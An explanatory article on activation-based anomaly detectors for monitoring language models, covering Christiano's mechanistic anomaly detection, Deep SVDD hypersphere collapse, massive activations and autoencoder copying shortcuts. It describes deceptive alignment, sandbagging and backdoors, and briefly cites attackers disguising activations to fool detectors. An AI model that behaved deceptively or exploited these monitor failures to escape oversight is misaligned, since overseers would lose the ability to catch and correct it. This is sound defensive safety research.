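# Degenerate solutions in detectors trained only on normal model activations, and how to avoid them

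## What a detector trained only on normal activations is

Anomaly detection builds a model of ordinary data and flags whatever departs from it. Banks, for example, use it to find fraudulent payments. AI safety researchers apply it to language models by recording a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) while it behaves as intended, fitting a detector to those recordings, and flagging later activations that look different. They hope the detector will flag deceptive or otherwise misaligned computation (computation directed at ends the developers did not intend) without being trained on examples of it. For some training objectives, however, a detector can achieve the best possible training result by giving every input the same score, which makes it useless for telling abnormal activations from normal ones.

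### Activations and the residual stream

Activations are the vectors of numbers a neural network computes while processing an input. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token a vector called its embedding. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it, sometimes using other tokens' vectors as well, and adds the result to it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Layers pass information to one another through it, so it is a natural place to attach a monitor.

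The detector is separate from the model it monitors. An operator runs a prompt through the model, copies the activation vector at a chosen layer and passes the copy to the detector, which returns a number. The model is frozen, so training the detector changes only the detector's parameters and cannot alter the activations. The operator has to choose a layer and decide how to handle the vectors from a text's many tokens. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026), for instance, uses layer 15 of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and averages the vectors over the model's whole response.

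### Why anyone would leave out the abnormal examples

The more familiar way to build a monitor is to train a classifier on labelled examples of honest and deceptive behaviour. For activations, the classifier is usually a linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the activation vector's coordinates with a cut-off. Probes take little compute and are often accurate on the kind of data they were trained on, but deceptive examples are hard to find. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) consider the case where aligned examples are plentiful and misaligned ones are very few, and try to train probes with only one to ten misaligned examples.

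Even those few may be doubtful. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, defined as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice may only be producing a conditioned response, and one placed in a fictional scenario that encourages lying may be role-playing. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so that an apparent lie is better described as a sincere answer. The paper accepts that a detector trained on simple cases might also work on strategic ones, but argues that nobody can currently test whether it does.

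Where researchers can test transfer between kinds of deception, the results are mixed. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-played deception and applied it to three other datasets. They measured ranking accuracy by AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading scenarios and 0.606 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Probes trained on the target datasets themselves scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the information was present in the activations, but the first probe's direction did not carry over. Using a language model to pick out more abstract directions, with no data from the target, raised the 0.706 to 0.881 but raised the sandbagging score only to 0.662. All of these results come from one model and one source dataset. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *One Probe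 Won't Catch Them All*. A single universal probe improved on their baseline by 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved on it by 0.108, which helps an operator who knows which type to expect.

A detector trained only on normal data can be built without specifying the types of anomaly in advance. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) argues that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and that those that do rarely represent everything that could go wrong, because anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly. It is easier to describe the normal cases and treat departures as suspect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies this reasoning to models with a secret trigger. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so a second model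 trained to match the first one's activations on ordinary prompts gets no training signal to reproduce the hidden behaviour. The mismatch between the two models' activations therefore grows when the trigger appears.

A detector trained only on normal activations has no information about what harm looks like, so a harmless but unfamiliar request may set it off. Ruff and colleagues point out that known anomalies, when available, can improve a detector considerably, and that training sets certified as entirely normal are rare. In practice, "normal" is an assumption about the data, which may include some undetected bad cases. An operator can also combine this approach with others. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding outlier detectors to trained classifiers consistently raised the share of alignment failures caught.

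### Christiano's proposal

The safety case for this kind of detector goes back largely to Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. In November 2022 he set out a programme called mechanistic anomaly detection in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true.

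Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault watched by cameras, and a model that predicts very well what the cameras will show. In the training data, the diamond always appears on camera because it is really there. On some new input the model again predicts a picture of a diamond, but this time a robber has swapped in a fake or tampered with the cameras. The predicted pictures are identical, but the model predicts them for different reasons. Christiano proposes finding an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond on the training data, the "normal reason", and then checking on each new input whether that explanation still accounts for the output.

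The general problem involves a training set $D$, a new input $x^*$, and a function $f$ that runs the model and computes some property of its output, such as whether the model predicts that the diamond will look safe. The task is to work out how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the same reasons that make $f$ vary on $D$, and how much comes from new ones. This differs from ordinary outlier detection because the model can process a strange input in an ordinary way or an innocuous-looking one in an unusual way.

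Christiano also sketches a decision rule that uses a small number $\varepsilon$, chosen to be larger than the share of bad reasons that the training data might contain. The rule covers every partial explanation that accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour on that data. If even one of them fails to account for a new case, the case is treated as abnormal. The rule is deliberately cautious, and it tolerates a slightly impure training set.

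Deceptive alignment is the most important application here. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training because good behaviour serves some other goal, then misbehaves once it can get away with it. During training, its answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its policy of answering honestly stays the same. After deployment, its answers vary for strategic reasons. Christiano hopes that a detector could distinguish these mechanisms even though they use the same parts of the network. As a practical test, he suggests backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and switched on by a trigger. Backdoors have since become the usual stand-in because researchers cannot reliably obtain models that deceive naturally, as Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) note in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*.

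Christiano raises a serious objection to his own scheme. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in the training data, and the model now finds a clever way to stop a real thief. Because the diamond is safe for a new reason, the detector may flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering. He thinks this may be tolerable for deceptive alignment, since humans can look at whatever the detector flags. A deeper doubt is whether different mechanisms can always be told apart. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), he compares the problem to a simple test for prime numbers that a few composite numbers also pass, for quite different reasons. Better tests separate them, but there is no obvious way to get from the simple test to a better one automatically. He put the chance that a suitable general principle holds, and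 is strong enough to rule out sensor tampering, at perhaps 20%. Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* (2026) he gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals, which include finding such explanations automatically, before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

Detectors that work on activations replace the question of whether an output arose for an unusual reason with the much cruder question of whether the activations look unusual. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) concede that there is no accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and they propose using benchmarks to make progress in the meantime. Relying on unusual activations assumes that abnormal mechanisms detectably change the activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite work in which attackers defeated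 that assumption by disguising a model's activations.

### Scores, thresholds and distances

A detector gives each activation an anomaly score, a number meant to be low for normal inputs and high for abnormal ones. The operator picks a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that are flagged. The operator can set this rate without any abnormal examples by scoring a fresh batch of normal data and putting the threshold where, say, 1% of the batch lies above it. Even 1% is a lot for a busy system, since a million normal requests would produce ten thousand false alarms.

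Measuring the share of abnormal inputs that the detector catches requires abnormal examples. So does computing the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. If three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two abnormal ones score 3 and 5, the abnormal input scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.83. A detector that gives every input the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, because every pairing is a tie. Researchers therefore keep some known abnormal cases for evaluation even when they train without them.

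The standard simple score is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the mean of the normal data with each direction measured in units of the normal data's spread along it. For an activation $x$, with $\mu$ the mean of the normal activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix (a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together), it is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

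Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, run prompts on which the model behaves normally, compute the mean and covariance of the activations at each layer, and score new prompts by their Mahalanobis distance from the mean. This distance suits the residual stream because rotating the coordinate axes doesn't change it. Elhage and colleagues observe that the stream's axes have no special meaning, since rotating them, along with the weights that use them, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

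A small example will serve from here on. Suppose the activations have only two coordinates, and the coordinates are uncorrelated in normal data. Their mean is (5, 0), and their standard deviations are 2 and 0.2. Now an abnormal activation arrives at (5, 2). Its first coordinate is exactly average. Its second is 2 units from the mean, which is ten standard deviations, so

$$d = \sqrt{\left(\tfrac{5-5}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{2-0}{0.2}\right)^2} = 10.$$

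If the normal data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a threshold of about 3.03 gives a false positive rate of 1%, and the abnormal activation lies far above it. Ordinary distance does much worse. The abnormal activation is only 2 units from the mean, and about 32% of normal activations are farther away because the first coordinate varies so much. The anomaly is detectable because it deviates in a direction in which normal data vary very little.

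### What training has to go on

The Mahalanobis distance is computed directly on the activations. Other detectors first pass them through an encoder, a trainable function that maps activations into the space where the score is computed. A good encoder might bring out differences that are obscured in the raw coordinates. Ruff and colleagues treat this as a main distinction in the field, between older methods that fix the representation in advance and deep methods that learn it as part of the training objective.

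Training also needs a target for the detector to match. A target is fixed if training cannot change it. A detector that has to reproduce the frozen model's activations has a fixed target, because the detector doesn't affect those activations. A target is learned if training can change it, as when one encoder has to match the output of a second encoder that is also being trained.

In either case the training loss is computed only on normal activations, so the point (5, 2) never enters it. Suppose the Mahalanobis detector from the example were changed to return the usual distance up to 5 and zero beyond that. Among a hundred thousand Gaussian normal activations, fewer than one on average would lie that far out, so the two detectors will usually give identical scores on the whole training set, and therefore identical values of any loss computed from those scores. Yet the original detector gives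 the abnormal activation a score of 10 and the changed one gives it 0. Only the fixed form of the Mahalanobis formula rules out the changed detector, and a flexible encoder has no such constraint. The loss need not be lower for an encoder that keeps (5, 2) apart from the normal data. If the loss falls as normal activations land closer together, an encoder can minimise it by mapping every input to the same point, a failure known as complete collapse.

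## How training can end in a useless detector

A degenerate solution is a setting of the detector's parameters that brings the training loss to, or very close to, the lowest value the detector's design allows, but produces scores that do not separate abnormal inputs from normal ones. More training cannot fix this, because the fault is in the objective and the loss can barely fall any further. A detector that scores badly because its training stopped too early is not degenerate, since more training might help. A detector can also be degenerate for one kind of anomaly and useful for another.

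### Complete and dimensional collapse

The training loss can be badly misleading, as in an experiment on images where the most useful of three encoders had the highest loss. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, trained encoders to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph, with the squared distance between the outputs as the loss. The plain encoder reached a loss of 0.00 by giving every photograph the same output, and a linear classifier using its learned representation classified only 35% of photographs correctly. In a second version, the researchers rescaled each of the 128 output coordinates to have a standard deviation of 1, which rules out a constant output. The loss rose to 7.01 and the accuracy to 71%, but the average correlation between coordinates was 0.99, so the 128 coordinates nearly repeated a single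 number. Removing the correlations as well raised the loss to 39.04 and the accuracy to 84%.

The plain encoder suffered complete collapse, while the rescaled one suffered dimensional collapse, in which the outputs vary along only a few directions. Under complete collapse, all eigenvalues of the outputs' covariance matrix are zero, whereas under dimensional collapse a few are well above zero and the rest are at or near it. Preventing complete collapse does not prevent dimensional collapse. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) reports that some of the 128 directions still collapsed in a standard image method that pushes the outputs for different images apart.

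One-class learning, which trains only on normal data, also draws outputs together deliberately. It assumes that most normal data occupy a small, bounded region, while anomalies may lie anywhere outside it. Ruff and colleagues call this the concentration assumption in their review of the field. An encoder that sent all normal activations to one point and all abnormal ones elsewhere would be perfect. On normal data alone, it would be indistinguishable from a completely collapsed encoder, because the outputs of both have zero covariance. Collapse is harmful when the encoder also maps abnormal inputs to that point.

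Detection depends on how far abnormal outputs lie from the centre compared with normal ones. Dividing every output and the centre by 100 makes all squared distances ten thousand times smaller, which greatly lowers the loss, but the ranking of inputs, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same.

Dimensional collapse can be harmless, depending on which direction survives. In the earlier two-coordinate example, normal activations have mean (5, 0) and standard deviations 2 and 0.2, and an abnormal activation lies at (5, 2). An encoder that outputs only the second coordinate still separates the abnormal activation clearly, but one that outputs only the first places it exactly on the mean. *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?* (2022) also finds that dimensional collapse sometimes helps. The danger for a monitor is that the training objective determines which direction survives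 without any information about anomalies.

### Deep SVDD and its trivial solutions

The classic case is Deep Support Vector Data Description, or Deep SVDD, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced for images. An older method, SVDD, draws the smallest sphere that encloses most of the normal data and flags whatever falls outside. Deep SVDD also trains the encoder that maps the data into the space where the sphere sits. Write $\phi(x;\mathcal{W})$ for the output of an encoder with weight matrices $\mathcal{W} = \{W^1,\dots,W^L\}$, and $c$ for the centre of the sphere. The one-class version of the objective is

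$$\min_{\mathcal{W}}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\phi(x_i;\mathcal{W})-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert W^\ell\rVert_F^2 .$$

The first term is the average squared distance of the normal outputs from the centre. The second, called weight decay, is a small penalty on large weights. After training, the anomaly score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre,

$$s(x)=\lVert\phi(x;\mathcal{W}^*)-c\rVert^2 .$$

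A second version of the objective also learns a radius and lets a chosen share of the training data fall outside the sphere.

Ruff and colleagues reason that an encoder must find what varied normal examples have in common to map them close to one point, and that anomalies, which lack those common features, will end up farther away. They tested this by treating one class of images as normal and the other nine as abnormal. On handwritten digits, the one-class version reached AUROCs between 0.885 and 0.997, depending on the digit. On small colour photographs, it ranged from 0.508 for birds, which is close to chance, to 0.759 for ships. The method can work, but they prove in the same paper that, without certain precautions, the objective has optimal solutions that are useless.

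The first arises if training can move the centre. If every weight in the encoder is zero, each layer multiplies its input by zero, so the encoder outputs the same point $c_0$ for every input. If the centre is also at $c_0$, every distance in the first term is zero, and so is the weight decay. Neither term can be negative, so no other solution does better. The paper calls this failure hypersphere collapse because the sphere has shrunk to a point, with every input at its centre. The proof also shows that fixing the centre in advance does not prevent collapse if that centre is $c_0$.

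Bias terms open another route even when the centre is fixed somewhere else. A bias is a learned constant that a layer adds to its weighted inputs, so that the layer computes

$$z^\ell=\sigma\!\left(W^\ell z^{\ell-1}+b^\ell\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function, a simple nonlinear function applied to each coordinate. If $W^\ell=0$, the layer's output is $\sigma(b^\ell)$, which no longer depends on the input. Training can then choose $b^\ell$ and the later weights so that the encoder's final output is $c$, provided that the later layers can reach $c$ at all. Every distance is again zero. The proof ignores weight decay, which may add a little to the loss when the later weights are not zero. If the bias sits in a linear last layer, even that cost vanishes, because the encoder can set all its weights to zero and the bias to $c$.

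Bounded activation functions can produce a bias even in a network built without bias terms. The sigmoid function rises from 0 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. Suppose one input coordinate is always at least 1. A unit that multiplies it by 10 and gives the other coordinates zero weight outputs at least 0.99995 on every input, and the next layer can use that output as a constant. The proposition in the paper covers any monotonic activation function with a non-zero upper or lower bound, as long as some coordinate has the same sign on all inputs. ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, is bounded only at zero, and a constant zero cannot serve as a bias.

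To avoid a useless detector, the designer therefore follows three rules: fix the centre before training, away from the all-zero output; leave out all bias terms; and use activation functions that are unbounded or bounded only by zero. In their experiments, Ruff and colleagues set the centre to the initial encoder's mean output over the training data. They removed the biases and used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.1.

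The result about biases also shows that fixing the target is not enough to prevent a useless detector. The centre is the same for every input, so a constant output matches it perfectly. A detector that has to reproduce each activation has a different target for each input, so no constant output can match them all, but the detector may learn to copy abnormal activations as well as normal ones.

A detector can also collapse when the underlying network is frozen, if the layer on top is trainable. Detectors on a language model's activations usually have this setup. Gui, Wu and Fan (2021), in *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection*, add one trainable linear layer to a frozen image network and train it to bring each normal image close to its nearest normal neighbours. They observe that an all-zero layer maps every image to zero, and they add a term that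 keeps the new features near the old ones. On the same colour photographs on which Deep SVDD performed poorly, the trained layer achieved an average AUROC of 0.970, compared with 0.966 for the frozen features alone. In this case, training the layer improved AUROC by only 0.004 and introduced a risk of collapse.

The rules also have drawbacks. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) argues that an encoder without biases may learn worse features, and proposes adding penalties instead. Hypersphere collapse is still the first weakness of Deep SVDD that Yang, Huang and colleagues try to fix in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026), and their method needs a few labelled anomalies.

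### What the rules leave open

The three rules exclude particular ways of producing a constant output. They do not require the encoder to preserve any information, and a linear encoder shows the consequence exactly. Let $\phi(x)=Wx$ with no bias and a fixed centre $c\neq 0$, so that all three rules hold. Let $m$ be the mean of the normal activations and $S=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ their second-moment matrix, which equals the covariance matrix plus $mm^\top$. Leaving out weight decay, the loss is

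$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Wx-c\rVert^2=\operatorname{tr}(WSW^\top)-2c^\top Wm+\lVert c\rVert^2 .$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives $WS=cm^\top$. If $S$ is invertible, the only optimum is

$$W=c\,m^\top S^{-1}.$$

This matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. However many output dimensions the encoder has, every output is a multiple of $c$, and the score is

$$s(x)=\lVert c\rVert^2\left(1-m^\top S^{-1}x\right)^2 .$$

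The score depends on the activation only through the single number $m^\top S^{-1}x$. If the activation has 4,096 coordinates, the encoder discards 4,095 directions. Weight decay adds a multiple of the identity matrix to $S$ but leaves the encoder's rank at one.

In the two-coordinate example, $S$ is diagonal with entries $2^2+5^2=29$ and $0.2^2=0.04$, so $m^\top S^{-1}=(5/29,\ 0)$. The encoder ignores the second coordinate, the one that gives the anomaly away. The average score of normal activations is $\tfrac{4}{29}\lVert c\rVert^2\approx 0.138\lVert c\rVert^2$. The abnormal activation scores

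$$\left(1-\tfrac{25}{29}\right)^2\lVert c\rVert^2\approx 0.019\lVert c\rVert^2 ,$$

so it looks more normal than average. If the normal data are Gaussian, about 71% of them score higher than it does, and the AUROC for anomalies at this point is 0.29, well below chance. Moving the abnormal activation to (5, 1000) would change nothing.

The encoder drops the second coordinate because it averages zero and is uncorrelated with the first, so using it would only add noise when mapping normal activations to the fixed point $c$. The outcome therefore depends on where the origin is. Adding 1 to the second coordinate of every activation, normal and abnormal alike, makes the optimal encoder rely heavily on that coordinate. The anomaly then scores about $2.3\lVert c\rVert^2$, against a normal average of $0.031\lVert c\rVert^2$. The shift doesn't change what is abnormal, and the anomaly's Mahalanobis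 distance is 10 either way.

Many data pipelines make the opposite shift, centring their inputs by subtracting the mean. With $m=0$ the optimum is $W=0$, and every input, normal or abnormal, scores $\lVert c\rVert^2$. The detector has collapsed completely even though it obeys all three rules. The loss is not close to zero, so anyone checking for collapse by looking for a suspiciously small loss would miss it.

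Part of this result also holds for deeper encoders. If an encoder's last layer is linear, its outputs can be projected onto the line through zero and $c$. This removes the part of the squared distance to $c$ that is perpendicular to the line and leaves the rest unchanged. The projection can be absorbed into the last layer's weights without increasing the weight decay. An optimal encoder therefore puts every normal output on that line, and with weight decay every abnormal output as well. The position along the line may still be a complicated function of all the input coordinates, so a deep encoder can detect anomalies that a linear one misses, as the results on handwritten digits show. But that position is a single number, and making it sensitive to anything that stays constant in normal data doesn't reduce the loss.

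### Near-constant coordinates in language models

Without a bias, the encoder has to build its constant output from the activations, and a coordinate that hardly varies makes this easy. Suppose the example has a third coordinate with mean 20 and standard deviation 0.2, uncorrelated with the other two. An encoder that divides this coordinate by 20 and multiplies the result by $c$ sends every normal activation almost exactly to $c$. The lowest possible loss falls from $0.138\lVert c\rVert^2$ to $0.0001\lVert c\rVert^2$, but the detector gets worse. For an activation at (25, 0, 20), whose first coordinate is ten standard deviations too high, the score drops from about $11\lVert c\rVert^2$ with the old encoder to about $0.000006\lVert c\rVert^2$ with the new one, well below the normal average.

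For a linear encoder, the lowest possible loss is $\lVert c\rVert^2/(1+q)$, where $q=m^\top\Sigma^{-1}m$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the normal mean $m$ to the origin and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, $q$ is the sum of each coordinate's squared ratio of mean to standard deviation, so either one large ratio or many small ones can make the loss tiny. With 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a mean of half a standard deviation, $q$ is 1,024 and the loss can fall to about a thousandth of $\lVert c\rVert^2$. A linear combination of many coordinates can therefore be nearly constant even if no single coordinate is.

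*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a handful of coordinates in language models have enormous values at particular tokens. In the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model, the largest value is around 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2. These values barely depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest by magnitude averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and in the thirteen-billion-parameter model it averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6. An encoder that reads only those token positions could use the coordinate with the largest value to reduce the loss to about 0.3% of $\lVert c\rVert^2$ in the smaller model and 0.013% in the larger.

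The monitored model itself uses these values as biases. When the researchers set four of them to zero in the smaller model, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 5.47 to infinity. Setting them to their averages instead left it at 5.47. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirms the phenomenon in six models from four families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

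The effect on a detector depends on which tokens it reads. In the smaller LLaMA2 model, massive activations occur only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed each vocabulary item at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and over 98% of the items produced massive activations. Vectors at such positions contain almost no information about the text. In *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that after normalisation the coordinates of these vectors have a variance of about 0.0001, compared with about 1 for ordinary tokens, and that replacing the whole vector with a precomputed average does not harm the model's performance. A detector that read only these positions would therefore detect very little, however well its training went.

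The massive values are absent at most other tokens. A detector that averages over a whole text, including the first token, therefore dilutes them. A value of 2,557 at one token adds about 26 to the average over 100 tokens and about 13 over 200. The averaged coordinate then depends mostly on the text's length, so it can serve as a bias only if the normal texts are all about equally long.

Outlier features are different and more persistent, because they affect most tokens. *LLM.int8()* (2022), a paper on compressing models, defines them as coordinates that reach a magnitude of at least 6 across many layers and positions. In models with 6.7 billion parameters or more, they appeared in every layer and at about 75% of token positions, but in at most seven coordinates. Almost all were either always positive or always negative, which nearly meets the condition for a bounded activation function to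 produce a bias. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) adds that their distribution appears shifted away from zero, where ordinary coordinates are centred, and not just stretched. A shift raises the ratio of mean to standard deviation, which makes it easier for the encoder to produce a constant. *SmoothQuant+* (2023) also reports that these coordinates vary little from token to token.

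The last layer has its own outliers. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) looked for coordinates whose typical value is among the most extreme 1% in the layer, and found between 4 and 38 in each of eight models. Most were not outliers in earlier layers, so an operator who moves a detector to another layer has to check for outliers again. In most of the models, these coordinates help to predict common words such as "the". Their values partly follow the frequency of the predicted word, so they are less constant than massive activations and a poorer substitute for a bias.

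A nonlinear encoder can also use the length of the activation vector to produce a nearly constant output. In Llama-style models, each block first rescales its input so that every vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, and then applies a learned rescaling to each coordinate. Suppose a detector reads the activations between these two steps. A wide layer of ReLU units with random weights and no biases can estimate a vector's length, since the average output of the units is roughly proportional to it. The next layer can multiply that estimate by $c$ and divide by the known length. The result is close to $c$ for every activation, including abnormal ones, because the model rescales them all to the same length.

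## Detectors that reproduce a fixed set of activations

The simplest detector with a fixed target for each input is an autoencoder, a network trained to output the same activation it receives. Other detectors predict a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's, or use one language model trained to reproduce another's activations. The anomaly score is the size of the error. A detector trained only on normal data sometimes reproduces abnormal activations just as accurately as normal ones, although designers expect it to make larger errors on them.

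### Why a constant output is not optimal

Write $x$ for the activation the detector reads, $t$ for its target and $g(x)$ for its output. Training minimises the average of $\lVert g(x)-t\rVert^2$ over normal data. If the detector outputs the same vector $b$ for every input, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert b-t\rVert^2=\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(t)+\lVert b-\mathbb{E}[t]\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(t)$ is the sum of the variances of the target's coordinates. The best constant is the target's mean, and its loss is the target's total variance. In Deep SVDD the target is the centre of the sphere, which has no variance, so a constant output can reach a loss of zero. Activations do vary, and the lowest loss that any function of $x$ can reach is

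$$\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(t)-\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[t\mid x]\big).$$

The second term is the part of the target's variance that the input predicts. If it is positive, some non-constant detector has a lower loss than the best constant one. An autoencoder's input is its target, so the input predicts all of the variance and the lowest possible loss is zero.

In the two-coordinate example, the normal activations have standard deviations of 2 and 0.2, so a constant output has a loss of at least 4 + 0.04 = 4.04. An autoencoder that reproduces the first coordinate and outputs zero for the second has a loss of 0.04.

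Even a detector stuck at a constant output would give inputs different scores, because their targets would still differ. Each score would be the target's squared distance from the mean. The abnormal activation at (5, 2) would score 4, and about 32% of normal activations would score higher, for an AUROC of about 0.68. This is poor, but better than the AUROC of 0.5 that a completely collapsed encoder would get.

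A detector can do much better than a constant, however, and still learn next to nothing about what the model computes. In the smaller LLaMA2 model, for instance, the massive activation at the first token gives its coordinate a variance of about 65,000 over texts of 100 tokens, while all the ordinary coordinates together probably add a few hundred. A detector that learned only to recognise first tokens would therefore remove almost all of the loss. An operator can avoid this by leaving out those tokens or rescaling the coordinates.

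A fixed target can also protect a detector that learns its own space. Hojjati and Armanfard (2021), in *DASVDD*, add a decoder to Deep SVDD, so that the encoder has to keep enough information to reconstruct its input. The loss for each input becomes

$$\lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert z-c\rVert^2 ,$$

where $z$ is the encoder's output, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the distance from the centre. If all the weights are zero, every reconstruction is the same and the first term stays large. Training can therefore move the centre and use biases, both of which Deep SVDD has to forbid. Hojjati and Armanfard warn that a very high $\gamma$ would bring the collapse back.

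The combined loss still allows a degenerate solution. The encoder can divide its outputs by 1,000, with the centre shrinking to match, while the decoder multiplies them by 1,000. The reconstruction stays the same and the distance term becomes a million times smaller. Because the objective doesn't penalise the decoder's larger weights, the distance term may contribute almost nothing to the score, and the detector would then be an ordinary autoencoder with the same weaknesses.

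### The copying solution

An autoencoder can fail as a detector if it reconstructs abnormal activations as well as normal ones. In the example, a linear autoencoder with two hidden units can pass both coordinates through unchanged, so its error is zero on the abnormal activation as well as on every normal one. With a single hidden unit, it minimizes its training error by keeping only the first coordinate, which varies more. It then reconstructs (5, 2) as (5, 0), a squared error of 4, compared with an average of 0.04 on normal activations. The narrower autoencoder therefore detects the abnormal activation, even though its training loss is higher.

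The other designs have copying solutions too. A frozen model computes its later activations from its earlier ones in the same way whether an input is normal or abnormal, so a detector that learned this computation exactly would make no errors on either. Layers only add to the residual stream, so even a detector that returns its input unchanged is partly right on both normal and abnormal inputs. The operator can remove this shortcut by training the detector to predict the difference between the earlier and later activations. A detector that reads only one token also cannot predict what the later layers bring in from other tokens, which adds to its error on normal text.

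In practice, detectors can learn to copy their inputs. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) trained three kinds of network to reproduce the features that a frozen image network computes for photographs of defect-free industrial products in 15 categories, such as screws, bottles and carpets. The loss kept falling during training, but the networks' ability to detect defects peaked and then dropped severely. The paper attributes the drop to an "identical shortcut", in which a network copies its input whether or not the input is normal. For example, a fully connected layer computes $xw+b$, so it can reproduce any input closely when $w$ is near the identity matrix and $b$ is near zero.

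You et al. repeated the experiment with a separate fully connected network for each category, and this time detection kept improving as the loss fell. The single network for all 15 categories had a lower reconstruction error than the separate networks but detected defects much less well. You et al. reason that normal data from many categories are hard to model, which makes copying the input easier. If they are right, a detector for a general-purpose language model is at high risk of learning to copy, since ordinary requests vary far more than photographs of one kind of object, such as screws. An operator cannot avoid this by stopping training when detection peaks, because finding the peak requires abnormal examples.

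Autoencoders that can copy their input don't always learn to. *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (Yong and Brintrup, 2022) compared autoencoders with and without a bottleneck, a narrow layer that the input must pass through. When trained on small colour photographs and tested on pictures of house numbers, a plain autoencoder with a bottleneck had an AUROC of 0.686. A version with a wide middle layer and connections that skip past it reached 0.820, even though it could have copied its input. On another pair of datasets, clothing and handwritten digits, the same change lowered the AUROC from 0.986 to 0.858.

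Yong and Brintrup suggest that the network's nonlinearity and the randomness of training keep it away from the identity function. But they trained their image models for only 20 passes through the data, and You and colleagues saw the drop after a period of improvement, so longer training might have produced more copying. According to both papers, a detector with room to copy may or may not do so, and the operator can't tell from the training loss which has happened.

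### Limiting what the detector can copy

A bottleneck is the usual way to keep an autoencoder from learning to copy its input. *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (2024) proves that an autoencoder cannot learn the identity function if its bottleneck has fewer than half as many dimensions as the layer before it, and concludes that more complicated remedies are unnecessary. For a linear autoencoder, any bottleneck narrower than the input is enough. But a detector that cannot copy every input may still copy many abnormal ones.

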